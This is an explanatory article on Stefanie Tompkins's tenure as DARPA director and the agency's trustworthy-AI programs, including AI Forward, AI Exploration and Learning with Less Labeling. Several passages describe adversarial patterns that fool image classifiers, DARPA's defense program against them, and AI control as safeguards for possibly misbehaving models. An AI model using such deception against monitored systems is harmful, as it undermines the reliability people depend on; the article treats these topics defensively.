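# Stefanie Tompkins at DARPA, 2021–2025, and the agency's work on trustworthy AI

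## Tompkins, DARPA and the AI research she took over in 2021

Stefanie Tompkins is an American geologist who directed the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) from 15 March 2021 to 20 January 2025. DARPA funds high-risk research for the US Department of Defense. Its mission is to surprise opponents with new technological capabilities and to prevent them from doing the same to the United States. Her term included the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the rush into generative AI, which produces text, images and code. DARPA uses "trustworthy AI" to mean AI that people can justifiably rely on in national security missions, even when an adversary is working against it. In 2023, the agency began two efforts toward this goal: AI Forward, a search for new research directions, and the AI Cyber Challenge, a prize contest for software that finds and repairs security flaws.

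Much of DARPA's AI research from 2021 to 2025 began before Tompkins became director, and other people designed and ran it, so her part is not always easy to identify.

### From lunar geology to the director's office

Tompkins studied geology and geophysics at Princeton and then served in the US Army from 1987 to 1991 as a military intelligence officer, leading a platoon in South Korea. She earned a master's degree and a doctorate in geology at Brown University. *Rapid Research* (Brook, 2021), a profile for Brown's alumni magazine, mentions that her dissertation was on the composition of the lunar crust. She studied the crust using the central peaks of impact craters, where rock from deep below has risen to the surface. She then spent ten years at Science Applications International Corporation, a large government contractor, working on planetary mapping, geology and imaging spectroscopy (identifying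 materials by the light they reflect).

Tompkins joined DARPA in 2007 as a program manager in its Strategic Technology Office. Her official biography, DARPA's *Dr. Stefanie Tompkins*, lists her programs there as navigation without GPS and the manufacture of optical components. She later became deputy director of that office, DARPA's chief of staff, and director of the Defense Sciences Office, the most exploratory of DARPA's offices. From 2017 into early 2018 she was the agency's acting deputy director. In February 2018 she left for the Colorado School of Mines, where she was vice president for research and technology transfer until DARPA (2021) announced her return as its 23rd director.

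Tompkins knew the agency very well when she took the post, and her research background was outside AI. She told Brook that geology is good training for looking across disciplines, which fairly describes the job.

The directorship is a political appointment that does not need Senate confirmation, and it had been changing hands quickly. Victoria Coleman had resigned in January 2021 after four months, and Peter Highnam, who filled in as acting director, stayed on as Tompkins's deputy. Tompkins left when the Biden administration ended. Rob McHenry then served as acting director, according to DefenseScoop's *Trump administration picks new DARPA director* (2025). Stephen Winchell, a physicist who had led AI and autonomy work elsewhere in the Pentagon, was sworn in as the 24th director on 20 May 2025 (DARPA, 2025). By then Tompkins had returned to Mines, this time as provost, an appointment the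 school had announced in a press release (The Manila Times, 2025).

### What a director of DARPA decides

DARPA pays others to do its research and has no laboratories of its own. Its budget was $3.5 billion in fiscal year 2021. Companies did about 62 percent of the work by value in 2020 and universities about 18 percent, according to *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress. The agency has six technical offices, each with its own director and subject area. The Information Innovation Office (I2O), which covers computing and cybersecurity, matters most for AI.

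Programs usually start one level further down, with a program manager. DARPA has about 100 of them, many from universities and companies, and hires them for three to five years at a time. Joshua Elliott, who managed programs in I2O from 2017 to 2023, described the usual path in the Statecraft interview *How to Run Good DARPA Programs*. A manager develops an idea into a program and pitches it to the leadership. If the leaders approve it, the manager gets a budget and a mandate, calls for proposals, and chooses which teams to fund, subject to the office leaders' approval. After that the manager has broad freedom to run the program, which is reviewed about once a year by the office's leadership or the director's.

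This is an unusual amount of freedom for a federal official. Program managers at the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency that funds basic research, generally inherit their programs and have to use panels of outside reviewers, which are optional at DARPA. But the director of the technical office and the director of DARPA must both agree to support a project or to end it, according to a Congressional Research Service footnote.

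By late 2024, two councils also approved funding, as I2O staff explained to prospective contractors in a session that DARPA (2024) published. A Tech Council approved money for new programs, and a Transition Council approved more money for existing programs that had already achieved their "technical miracle" and now had to reach users. The staff also said that applicants for jobs in the office first write short answers to the opening questions of the Heilmeier Catechism, a checklist named after a 1970s DARPA director: what are you trying to do, how is it done today, and what is new in your approach? Applicants then interview with program managers and the office's leaders, and those who pass meet the agency's director last.

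Agency-wide priorities can fairly be called the director's decisions, since the leadership sets them, and so can consent to the programs that started or stopped during Tompkins's term, since the rules required it. Somebody else normally came up with the technical idea behind a program and chose who would carry it out, so crediting Tompkins with either would need specific evidence. Her own description fits this division. In Impact: Research at Brown's *Stefanie Tompkins MSC’93, PHD’97*, she wrote of seeing hundreds of new ideas across many fields and having to judge which ones to take risks on. She told Brook that the directorship was more administrative than her earlier roles, and described it as a way of protecting the working environment for the next generation of program managers. The priorities she named in that interview were speed and a firmer place for ethical considerations in how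 DARPA develops technology.

DARPA's size also limits how closely any director can follow a single program. Tompkins told a Senate subcommittee on 6 April 2022 that the agency had just under 200 government employees, supported by contractors, and about 250 active programs (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense's Posture for Support*, 2022). It started about 50 programs a year and ended about as many. At that rate, a program lasts five years on average, and a director approves roughly one new program a week.

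### Success, failure and the 23 percent

When Senator Rick Scott asked at the same hearing what success meant for her agency, Tompkins answered that it depends on when you look. DARPA checks its current and recent programs for "transition", its term for a technology passing into real use. It also looks back, and often finds that something it funded one or two decades earlier has changed how the military operates. Tompkins described these as the big successes, which nobody can count while the program is still running. She also told the senators that if none of the programs failed, DARPA would not be taking enough risk.

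Senator Mark Kelly asked Tompkins what share of the research never reaches the people it is for. She said that such statistics are hard to keep, but that in the last figures she had seen, which tracked about eight routes by which research moves into use, about 23 percent of efforts "did not go anywhere". She said this was usually because DARPA had tried "something really crazy" and it had not worked.

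Tompkins was quoting from memory, and she counted as "moving" anything that had found a next step, such as further work in another government laboratory. She did not know what share had reached soldiers, so her figures should not be read as a 77 percent success rate. They are also not comparable with the 45 percent transition rate reported at the same hearing by the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. Its director, Michael Brown, counted a project only once the prototype worked, a production contract was in place and there was money in the budget to scale it up. Elliott used a third standard. He thought that very few DARPA programs fail completely, because even those that miss their goal tend to advance their field.

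Record-keeping is also a problem. Heidi Shyu, the under secretary of defense to whom Tompkins reported, told the senators about a DARPA contract of about $1.5 million for microwave packaging. It led to an idea for a new kind of radar antenna, which Shyu helped to develop. About a decade later, the antenna helped the defense company Raytheon win a contract for a fighter aircraft. Shyu, who knew of the connection because she had been there, doubted that anyone had a record of it.

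Some DARPA projects have failed for reasons that have little to do with whether the technology works. In 2003 Congress restricted funds for Total Information Awareness, a program to search a very large database for signs of terrorist plans, after civil liberties groups and some members of Congress objected that it invaded privacy. A transition figure does not distinguish a program like that from one that failed because it was physically unworkable.

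### Three waves of AI

Along with the AI portfolio, Tompkins inherited DARPA's division of the history of AI into three "waves". John Launchbury, then head of I2O, explained it in a talk printed in Technica Curiosa's *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (2017). *Powerful But Limited*, a set of slides by Arati Prabhakar, an earlier director of the agency, also includes it.

The first is handcrafted knowledge, in which experts write down what they know as rules and the computer applies them to a case. In his testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2019), Highnam gave the example of tax-preparation software, which contains the tax code as a long series of conditions and works through them for each taxpayer. Such systems do well on narrow tasks, but writing the rules is slow and expensive, and the systems fail on cases that no rule covers.

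Statistical learning, the second wave, replaces the rules with examples. In Defense Media Network's illustration, a training program shows a neural network labeled photos of pets one at a time, making small adjustments to the strengths of the network's internal connections until it identifies each animal correctly. The trained network can then recognize dogs, cats and rabbits in new photos. Because it learned from examples and was never told what a rabbit is, it is hard to find out why it chose "rabbit" for a given photo.

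DARPA hoped to bring about the third wave, which it called contextual adaptation. Slides from DARPA (2018) summarize the three waves with one verb each: describe, recognize and explain. A third-wave system that labeled an animal "rabbit", for example, could give the long ears and the hutch as its reasons. It would also use what it knew about the setting to cope with an animal half hidden behind a fence.

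Prabhakar's slides call the second wave "amazingly effective" but fundamentally limited, which implies that progress would need new kinds of methods. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, have made it harder to separate the second wave from what follows it. They learn statistically from enormous amounts of text, yet they respond to context and produce explanations, though not necessarily reliable ones. Elliott had spent some $10 million to $12 million over four years on older language-processing methods for extracting cause-and-effect knowledge for analysts. When the new models arrived, he replaced most of that work with a language model given some extra training, which did as well on the first attempt and in some cases much better. He thought the premise had been sound when he pitched it, but he called the outcome a technical failure because he had not foreseen how fast the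 field would move.

### AI Next and AI Exploration

The portfolio was called AI Next. Steven Walker, then DARPA's director, announced it in September 2018, two and a half years before Tompkins took office. It was announced as an investment of more than $2 billion over several years, but some of that was for existing work. DARPA's *AI Next* describes some 50 "new and existing programs", and Walker said the plan would include all of the agency's AI investments, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Director Unveils AI Next Initiative to Focus on Third-Wave Artificial Intelligence*. Only part of it was third-wave research. In DSIAC's *Algorithmic Warfare*, Highnam said, "We haven't completed the second wave," and described three aims: to make statistical learning more robust, to apply it aggressively to new problems, and to explore what might come after it.

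By April 2022, nearly eight months before ChatGPT's release, the campaign had grown. In her written testimony for the Senate hearing, *Accelerating Innovation for the Warfighter*, Tompkins (2022) reported more than 39 programs to advance the state of the art in AI and more than 60 others that applied AI in some way, from sharing radio spectrum to finding and patching software flaws. She mentioned that afternoon that DARPA had about 250 active programs, so AI had a part in about two fifths of them.

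She gave the senators an example of each kind. The Learning with Less Labeling program was meant to advance AI. Machine-learning models trained on commercial data tend to fail on military problems, she wrote, because military images and recordings are often noisy or damaged, or come from different sensors. Retraining a model normally takes millions of hand-labeled examples, and the program aimed to cut that number by a factor of a million. For recognizing objects in images, researchers had cut it by a factor of a thousand, with a 10 percent loss in accuracy.

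SIGMA+, her example of applied AI, was a system for detecting chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats in cities. In a three-month pilot in 2021, researchers put sensors in Indianapolis police vehicles and measured the city's chemical and biological background so that algorithms could distinguish harmless stand-ins for chemical weapons from that background. Nuisance alarms fell by 75 percent. Tompkins did not give a matching figure for missed threats, which would be needed to judge whether the system was reliable.

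For ideas that were too uncertain for a full program there was a faster route, AI Exploration (AIE). It worked like this:

1. DARPA's offices published topics on a rolling basis, each asking whether some AI idea was feasible.
2. The agency made its awards within 90 days, of up to $1 million each.
3. The winning teams had 18 months to build a prototype and test the idea.
4. DARPA then judged whether the area was ready for a larger investment.

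By April 2022 it had made 244 awards on more than 37 topics, or six or seven teams per topic. If every team had received the maximum, the awards would have totaled $244 million, at most an eighth of what DARPA had committed to AI Next. Tompkins reported that "at least 2" significant research investments had followed from the results. Two out of 37 looks low, but the more recent awards would still have been within their 18 months, and an exploration that shows an idea is unworkable saves the agency the cost of a full program.

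## What "trustworthy AI" meant under Tompkins

By October 2023 roughly 70 percent of DARPA's programs involved AI in some way, according to Kathleen Fisher, who directed I2O. In DARPA's *AI Forward Recap Q&A* (2023), Fisher said that current AI "struggles with being trustworthy" and that researchers do not always understand why it works. Fisher and her deputy, Matt Turek, gave most of the public explanations of what DARPA meant by "trustworthy."

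Their office was working toward what it called "proficient" AI, which DARPA (2023) described as AI that people could trust with their lives "and not be foolish to do so". The last few words distinguish trust from trustworthiness. Trust is a person's attitude toward a machine, while trustworthiness is a property of the machine, so either can exist without the other. An analyst may believe a chatbot because it writes confidently, and a pilot may switch off an accurate warning system after one false alarm. Getting people to trust AI more would help the pilot but harm the analyst. Fisher's test is whether their trust is justified.

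### One image classifier, five properties

A program that identifies vehicles in aerial photographs might get 98 out of 100 right in the laboratory. Whether an army should rely on it depends on at least five properties, and the laboratory score measures only part of the first.

The program is reliable if it keeps performing that well on the kind of photograph its designers had in mind. But an average can hide mistakes concentrated in one kind of vehicle. If nearly all the program's mistakes are ambulances labeled as troop carriers, it is dangerous for ambulances even though it is reliable for trucks.

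Robustness is how well a program works when conditions change, for example because of smoke, dust or a different camera. A program's score on clear photographs is a poor guide to how it will do on blurred ones. The military images in Tompkins's 2022 testimony posed this problem.

Security matters because somebody may be trying to make the program fail. Unlike dust, an enemy can search for the one pattern that, painted on a truck's roof, makes the program label the truck a bus. The program might correctly identify 95 of 100 dusty trucks but none of 100 trucks painted with that pattern. Average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of security, which depends on the worst an attacker can do.

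Explainability is the extent to which people can find out why an AI system gave an answer. For example, a system that had learned to recognize tanks by the desert around them would seem accurate until it was shown a tank in a forest. A good explanation could expose the problem before then, but it would not fix it, and a convincing explanation may be false.

Even a program with all these strengths might be ethically or legally unacceptable for a particular job. It might be acceptable for sorting an archive, for example, but not for choosing targets without a human check. Measuring the program's accuracy can't determine whether the law of war permits it to choose targets that way, or who would be responsible for a mistake.

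DARPA's own description, in *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security*, calls for technology that operates reliably, interacts appropriately with people and meets national security and societal needs "in an ethical manner". This adds the relationship between the machine and its user, which a test of the classifier alone would miss. The description does not mention attacks, but Fisher's talks covered trustworthy AI in adversarial environments.

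### What Tompkins told Congress

The most detailed example of this research that Tompkins gave Congress was Assured Autonomy, which she described in a written statement to a Senate subcommittee in April 2021, about a month after she took office. The program sought mathematically verifiable ways to check that machines with learned components stay safe while they operate. Researchers tested its tools in a flight simulation and on a small aircraft as it taxied. When the tools detected an obstacle, the aircraft went around it. When they detected noise in the camera feed or something covering the camera, the aircraft stopped until it could safely continue.

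The system handled bad images by detecting that the camera was blocked and stopping the aircraft, rather than by using a better classifier. Stopping is safe on a taxiway but not in the air. Tompkins reported only "early signs of progress" after 18 months, and she did not say how many obstacles the tools had missed or how often they had stopped the aircraft for no reason.

The same statement listed the aims of AI Next, the campaign she had inherited: automation of Pentagon business processes, robustness and reliability, security and resilience, lower demands for power and data, and new methods such as explainability and commonsense reasoning. A year later, Tompkins repeated the list in almost the same words, leaving out only the business processes. This suggests that she was presenting an existing agenda. Neither list included ethics, although her 2021 statement ended by mentioning the "safe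 and responsible application" of powerful technologies.

Tompkins said far less about AI aloud. In 2021 she named it once, in a list of DARPA's work. When Senator Richard Shelby raised quantum technology and AI together, Barbara McQuiston, the Pentagon official beside her, answered and spoke about quantum technology. At the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in April 2022, Tompkins mentioned AI once, saying that new ways of testing military technology "with the assistance of AI" would let researchers explore thousands of missions faster than real time. Nobody asked her how DARPA would test the AI itself.

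Both hearings took place before the release of ChatGPT. After the release, the House held two hearings on closely related subjects, and Tompkins did not testify in open session at either. Heidi Shyu and William LaPlante, two under secretaries of defense, were the witnesses on 23 March 2023 at the hearing published as the House Armed Services Committee's *Science, Technology, and Innovation at the Department of Defense* (2024). The chairman told members that they would hear from DARPA representatives, whom he did not name, in a classified briefing afterward. A year later, three other Pentagon officials testified at the hearing published as the committee's *The Technology and AI Fight for 21st-Century Operations* (2025).

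Her public views on generative AI therefore come from interviews and conferences. In March 2024, for example, she said of the competition with China that "it's never as simple as ahead or behind" (Mitchell, 2024, *DARPA director cites U.S. advantages in AI race with China*).

### Why DARPA started AI Forward

DARPA (2023) announced AI Forward on 24 February 2023, asking how to build AI and machine learning systems that people can trust. Turek said in an interview for DefenseScoop's *How DARPA's AI Forward program seeks 'new directions'* that DARPA had thought of the program before ChatGPT came out, although the announcement three months after ChatGPT's release makes it look like a response. Fisher had already given a talk on trustworthy AI at a DARPA conference in September 2022, two months before the release.

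Companies were already spending heavily on AI, so DARPA had to explain what it would add. Turek described a "fundamental gap" between commercial AI and the needs of defense, and called the companies' systems "highly capable --or seemingly capable" (Luckenbaugh, *DARPA Hosts Workshops To Develop 'Trustworthy AI'*). The month OpenAI released GPT-4, he told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon might use it to draft or summarize documents, but that generative AI was not reliable enough for life-or-death decisions. On this view, whether a system is trustworthy depends on the job it is used for.

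Turek acknowledged that caution also carries risk, because adversaries might be willing to deploy such models much sooner than the United States. They could use them to analyze intelligence, automate targeted phishing, or generate false stories and the websites that carry them.

Turek placed large language models in DARPA's second wave, statistical learning, and said he had not seen "any successful examples yet" of the third. He described the third wave as a combination of rules and statistics that would give machines an understanding of context. He argued that a system needs that understanding to pursue a goal without harmful side effects. For example, a system told to get supplies to a base quickly should know, without a special rule, that the trucks must not cut through a schoolyard.

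His verdict applied to the models of March 2023. Such models blur the line between the waves, so a model's wave label is a weak guide to what it can do or whether anyone should rely on it.

### Theory, engineering and teamwork

DARPA divided the problem into three research areas: foundational theory, AI engineering and human-AI teaming. Turek explained the need for the first two by comparing AI development with building a bridge. An engineer who knows the span and the load can break the design into parts, use published standards to choose beams that will hold, and know that the parts will work together. He said AI developers instead build the bridge, drive cars and trucks over it and see whether it falls down. If it does, they try another design.

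That approach has statistical limits. Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of its uses. The chance that it passes *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. A perfect record in 3,000 tests supports, with 95 percent confidence, only the claim that the system fails less than about once in 1,000 uses. Supporting a claim of less than one failure in a million uses would take about three million tests without a failure. The result would also hold only for conditions like those in the tests, and an enemy will look for different conditions.

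Foundational theory was supposed to establish what a kind of system can and cannot do, so its designers could limit its use. AI engineering would turn that knowledge into methods for building systems that work as intended outside the laboratory. Turek wanted to know how to divide an intelligent system into parts and predict what they would do once connected. For large models like GPT-4, he said, "we certainly don't have a theory", and developers discovered many of a model's abilities only after building it.

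In its work on human-AI teaming, DARPA wanted machines that people of varied backgrounds could work with as they would with a good teammate. This aim can conflict with the others if fluency makes a machine more persuasive without making it more accurate.

### Eight hundred ideas

DARPA held two workshops in the summer of 2023, one online from 13 to 16 June and one in Boston from 31 July to 2 August. About 200 people from companies, universities and government took part. Applicants described their expertise and the ideas they thought most important, and a panel of government AI experts chose among them, looking for people who could produce new ideas. KnowInnovation, which ran the workshops, limited each to 100 participants. Fisher refused all requests to observe because earlier experience suggested that observers would make participants less engaged.

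DARPA published Fisher's account of the method. Participants finished sentences such as "Wouldn't it be great if" on sticky notes, put them on a wall and grouped similar ideas. Small groups then asked what it would take to achieve an idea and what might make it impossible, while people assigned to find weaknesses questioned the groups. The groups kept developing the ideas that enough people wanted to pursue. This reduced about 800 ideas, many of them overlapping, to 35, which the participants wrote up as three-page papers and presented in ten-minute videos.

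The most popular themes were quite different from the blurred images in Tompkins's testimony. One was human-AI alignment, which included systems that recognize a person's intent and ways to define intent formally. Others were describing social norms and values, detecting and resisting attempts to weaponize people's values, and anticipating attacks that use AI. Individual proposals included systems that can reason about their own strengths and weaknesses, and groups of specialized systems instead of one large model.

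One proposal, which bears on the difference between trust and trustworthiness, would add "friction" to a conversation with an AI so that the user stops to think and is not lulled by a confident tone. The friction would not make the AI more accurate, but the user would be less likely to trust it without good reason. Too much friction would presumably drive users away or slow them down in an emergency.

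Fisher called the format "wildly successful," citing the range of ideas and the participants' favorable comments, and thought DARPA should consider using it again. Those are fair measures of a brainstorming session, but a theme's popularity among 200 selected people does not show that research on it will succeed.

DARPA used the papers to help choose topics for AI Exploration, its quick funding route. Fisher expected three AI Exploration projects, one more than planned. Granted AI, a research grants website, lists three under AI Forward: Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams, Friction for Accountability in Conversational Transactions, and Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery. The second title matches the friction proposal, so at least one workshop idea seems to have led to funded research. DARPA's program managers could also draw on the papers when designing larger programs.

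Fisher expected DARPA to announce the projects by the end of 2023. On AI Exploration's usual schedule, a project announced that December could run until about September 2025. Tompkins left in January 2025, probably before she could know the results.

The public record does not show whether Tompkins proposed AI Forward, chose its research areas or merely approved it. I2O announced the initiative, and Fisher and Turek explained it, though as director she had to agree to the projects. Limited involvement would have suited her stated approach. In an *On Point* interview for AFCEA, an association of military communications and electronics professionals, she said her highest priority was to keep DARPA from becoming a "top-down, overly structured organization".

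### Ethics and the lesson of ARPANET

Tompkins spoke more directly about ethics, which she had named as a priority in 2021. She returned to the subject in the AFCEA interview, which followed President Biden's executive order on AI. She said that many of DARPA's new programs included questions about the ethical, legal and societal implications of a new technology, which the agency calls ELSI, and that new efforts might deal more directly with the ethics of autonomous systems. She also said that misuse of AI could do serious damage, both through its effects on society and the economy and through its use by hostile states.

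DefenseScoop's *DARPA moves to mitigate possible unintended consequences of AI* (2024) covered a NATO-themed event in July 2024 where Tompkins described a broader effort. Her example of unintended consequences was ARPANET, the DARPA computer network that preceded the internet. She said people at the time foresaw a surprising amount, including online games, but never imagined social media. She thought the unintended consequences of generative AI were similarly hard to predict.

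Tompkins thought DARPA could ask early on what a program would change if it succeeded, and collect the information policymakers would need. Without that information, she said, they tend toward extreme answers, such as banning a technology, when the situation calls for "subtlety and nuance". For the vehicle classifier, researchers might record errors by vehicle type, in clear air and in smoke, with and without a person checking the result. Officials could then permit some uses and forbid others.

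The ARPANET example also counts against the plan. If experts then could not imagine social media, they would not have known what information to collect about it. Tompkins's approach works best for consequences that somebody has already thought of, though these still include many of the problems with a targeting system.

According to DefenseScoop, the effort was meant to produce resources to help DARPA's staff handle AI more cautiously. Tompkins gave few details and named no finished guide, tool or rule. More than three years into her term, she still described the effort as something DARPA was "trying to flesh out".

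### Can anyone measure it?

A goal that covers blurred photographs, enemy tricks and the law of war is too broad for any single test, and some parts of it are much easier to measure than others. Researchers can count a classifier's errors on ordinary photographs and on photographs taken through smoke or with a different camera. Security is harder to measure because a successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one may only mean that the attacker was not clever enough. Tests of explanations have to involve people, to see whether the explanations help them catch more of the machine's mistakes. Ethical acceptability is a judgment, though the measurements can inform it.

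Turek thought AI Forward might lead to better measurement, perhaps through new benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing systems. But he warned that tests designed for people might not be valid for machines that work differently. A person who can solve hard problems can usually solve easy ones too, but an AI system may not be able to, so its high score can mean less than a person's. Workshop participants also proposed better evaluation as a basis for "meaningful trust".

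DARPA has since adopted a narrower agenda. *AI Forge* (2026) announced a joint effort with the National Science Foundation (NSF) on AI problems that matter for national security but that companies have little commercial reason to study. The accompanying report, DARPA (2026), names interpretability, control and adversarial robustness as the three research areas, all of them priorities in the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan. NSF says the program brought together frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies to agree on the main challenges.

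Adversarial robustness is the security property from the classifier example, and researchers can at least report how often a given kind of attack succeeds. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is harder to score because researchers don't agree on how to tell when they have understood one. Control departs from Fisher's test. In AI safety research, the word usually refers to safeguards that limit the harm a model can do even if it misbehaves, so they are most useful when nobody has shown that the model deserves trust.

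The three areas do not include human-AI teaming or ethics. Leaving them out makes the agenda easier to test, but a model could do well in all three and still mislead a user who believes it too readily.

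## Tompkins on generative AI and DARPA's role beside commercial labs

Tompkins had explained in 2023 why DARPA would keep funding AI research after the release of ChatGPT, and her reasoning was similar to that behind AI Forge.

### What she said in 2023 and 2024

The KPMG Board Leadership Center, which the accounting firm KPMG runs for company directors, asked Tompkins about ChatGPT in an interview. She said that large language models had "significant potential for technological (and societal) surprise" and that DARPA was tracking them closely. She added that the best unreleased models appeared to be significantly better than anything the public had seen.

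DARPA, which the US government founded after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, takes surprise seriously. In *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD*, a 2024 CSIS event transcript, Turek recalled that the size of the payload was a shock, though the launch itself was not necessarily one. The payload's size meant the Soviets might be able to deliver a nuclear weapon by missile. Language models were also already known in 2022, when people were surprised by how much they could do, but this capability belonged to American companies, and DARPA was observing it from outside.

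The interviewer also asked how much algorithmic bias should worry technologists. Tompkins called it a concern but said there was progress, and suggested treating AI as one component of a diverse team. She seems to have inferred the progress from the quality of the unreleased models, which is thin evidence because a more capable model isn't necessarily less biased.

Tompkins said DARPA would keep investing in AI specific to national security because national security needs "don't always align with industry needs." She said several DARPA programs were already exploring language models for national security problems, but she didn't name any.

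On 21 March 2024, in an interview at The Washington Post's Futurist Summit, Tompkins discussed DARPA's history, the effects of AI on society and the future of military technology. The interview is part of the Post's podcast *DARPA Director Stefanie Tompkins and Open AI's Anna Makanju* (2024). Five days later, Mitchell reported that Tompkins acknowledged the Chinese government had "vast data" on its citizens, but regarded the division of responsibilities between government and the private sector as consistent with American values and a strength in the competition with China. If she is right, DARPA can be useful without matching the companies' models.

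### From different needs to a government program

Different needs do not by themselves justify a government program. Hospitals and banks have unusual needs too, and companies sell them software. The argument for DARPA requires more steps:

1. Commercial labs build for commercial demand. Tompkins implied this, and Turek said it outright.
2. Military use brings poor data, adversaries and graver consequences. Tompkins described the data problem to the Senate in 2022. Turek described all three.
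3. Progress in the market will not close the gap unaided. This is inferred, but the conclusion does not follow without it.
4. DARPA should therefore fund what the labs will not. Tompkins said that DARPA would invest in AI for national security. The restriction to work the labs neglect is inferred from her reason for investing.

At CSIS on 27 March 2024, six days after the Post's summit, Turek said companies look for a business case and want a broad customer base quickly. He considered these aims valid, but said a company can choose where to offer its product, while an adversary may force the military to use AI where it would rather not. He repeated his view that language models suited paperwork but not life-or-death decisions, and added that even recommending such a decision to a human was very different from summarizing documents. Fisher made a similar distinction in GovConWire's *DARPA's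 Kathleen Fisher On The Promise and Pitfalls of AI*. She said the models' tendency to hallucinate might not matter much in some applications but could be "a really big problem" in national security.

Turek argued that the government has too little data. The leading models are trained on essentially everything on the internet, and he doubted that even the government's large holdings, such as satellite images, could compare. Most of those images are not online, so commercial models have probably been trained on few of them.

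Tompkins gave KPMG two reasons to doubt that markets would solve such problems, although she did not apply either to AI. One was secrecy, since the people with the best solutions often "are not even allowed to see the problems." DARPA had started a pilot program, BRIDGES, to connect small companies with classified research. The other was that when a large company buys a small one for a single product, the small company's other work can disappear. Tompkins had also seen companies buy a technology specifically to stop it competing with their own products.

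### A million labels, or a thousand, or one

Learning with Less Labeling, one of the two AI programs Tompkins described to the Senate in 2022, illustrates the data problem. DARPA launched it almost three years before she became director (DARPA, 2018). Companies can pay online crowds to label photographs cheaply, but an army can't send them secret images. According to DARPA's *Learning with Less Labeling*, labeling sensitive data can cost 100 times as much and take 50 times as long.

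Researchers had cut the number of labels a thousandfold by the time Tompkins testified, against a goal of a millionfold. What either figure means depends on how many labels the task needed in the first place:

| Labels once needed | With 1,000 times fewer | With 1,000,000 times fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1 |
| 1 billion | 1 million | 1,000 |
| 10 billion | 10 million | 10,000 |

Suppose an ordinary label costs five cents. A million labels would cost $50,000, or $5 million for secret images, which cost 100 times as much to label. A thousandfold reduction would cut the $5 million to $5,000, making it practical to retrain a model whenever a new sensor arrives.

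The full goal would leave the same task with a single label, which is too few to give a classifier an example of both a truck and a bus. The goal makes more sense for the bottom two rows, and DARPA said that deep neural networks typically needed one billion to ten billion labeled examples. Tompkins gave a separate target for adapting an existing model to new conditions: roughly 100 labels instead of millions.

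The 10 percent loss of accuracy that came with the thousandfold reduction is also larger than it sounds. A classifier that had been right 95 times in 100 would be right about 85 times, so its errors would roughly triple, from 5 to 15. A commander choosing targets should not accept that tradeoff, though an analyst sorting an archive might.

Tompkins called the result an early breakthrough and said DARPA was already sharing it with partners in the Defense Department. The program is now complete, but DARPA's page on it gives only the goals. It does not show whether the researchers got any closer to a millionfold reduction or recovered the lost accuracy.

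### How far general-purpose models closed the gap

By the end of 2023, general-purpose models were doing well on tasks they had not been specially trained for. *Revisiting Few-Shot Object Detection with Vision-Language Models* (Madan, Peri and colleagues, 2023) compared such models with detectors designed to learn from a few examples. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, a general model called GroundingDINO had an average precision of 48 without any examples, against 33 for the best specialized detectors. Average precision rewards finding objects and penalizes false alarms. But the researchers warned that a general model might still need adapting, because "truck" on the web may not mean what a particular user means by it. An army that needs to distinguish a fuel truck from a missile launcher would have the same difficulty.

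More recent work on satellite images is closer to the military problem. In *The Last Remote Sensing Model Built by Humans?* (2026), AI agents built the image models. Using six labeled image tiles, 0.2 percent of the training set, they built a land-cover mapping model that beat an older type of network trained on the whole set. An agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 needed 300 tiles to beat all 11 published methods in the comparison. These reductions in labeled data are not directly comparable with DARPA's, because each tile contains many labeled pixels.

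On three other tasks, the agents reached only 69 to 73 percent of their full-label score when given 0.5 to 1.4 percent of the labels. One of the three, HRSID, involves finding ships in radar images, which makes it the closest of these tasks to the unfamiliar military sensors in Tompkins's testimony.

Commercial progress has therefore closed much of the gap in labeling ordinary pictures and some satellite images, but less of it for radar. This weakens the claim that the market would not solve the data problem on its own. Neither study tested a model against an enemy trying to fool it.

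Whether the rest of the gap will close depends partly on what Turek called the scaling hypothesis, which holds that larger models trained on more data will keep getting more intelligent because getting better at predicting the next word requires an internal model of the world. If that is right, commercial development may produce military abilities as a by-product. Turek said he did not know where the ceiling was, but he doubted that scaling guaranteed human-level intelligence and thought new algorithms would be critical. He said he had never been less certain of the right technical approach. Six months later, at the event covered in Axios' *AI and the implications for U.S. defense* (2024), he still thought it important to maintain that uncertainty.

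His office had sometimes sounded more confident. In remarks from 2023 that DARPA published, an I2O speaker said that a shortage of Nvidia's H100 chips was slowing the companies down and had given DARPA "a little bit of breathing space," which turned out to be short. The speaker also thought that predictions of artificial general intelligence arriving soon were too optimistic, and complained that the companies' models were not fully transparent. That limited transparency is a better reason for public research than the chip shortage, since faster commercial progress does not make a company disclose more.

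### Four billion dollars

DARPA's budget for fiscal year 2024 was about $4.1 billion, which paid for research on subjects as varied as hypersonic missiles and spinal injuries. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent more than $50 billion on capital investments in 2024, mostly servers and data centers. That is over 12 times DARPA's budget, although Alphabet's spending also supported search, video and cloud computing. Shyu (2024), in *FY25 President's Budget Request*, put the Pentagon's entire science and technology request for fiscal year 2025 at $17.2 billion, about a third of Alphabet's figure.

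DARPA could not have built a larger model than the commercial labs, so the narrow role that Tompkins described suited it better. A small budget achieves the most on problems that the companies neglect or will help to solve. In the AI Cyber Challenge, for example, the companies gave contestants access to their models.

At CSIS, Turek described another such partnership, a DARPA program called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, which developed defenses against patterns designed to fool a classifier. Google researchers took part in some of the work, and DARPA released tools that anyone could use. One of Turek's examples, a sticker that makes a stop sign look like a speed limit sign, would worry any maker of self-driving cars. Companies have adversaries too, so the difference between commercial and military needs is partly one of degree.

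Sometimes DARPA's advantage is being early. David Doermann, a program manager, began planning research on detecting manipulated images and video in 2015, when Photoshop was one of the concerns. The program started in 2016, and a successor that Turek designed followed in 2020. By 2024 DARPA was releasing some of the successor's algorithms, hoping companies would build products from them. Turek said the government could not be the only funder of such defenses.

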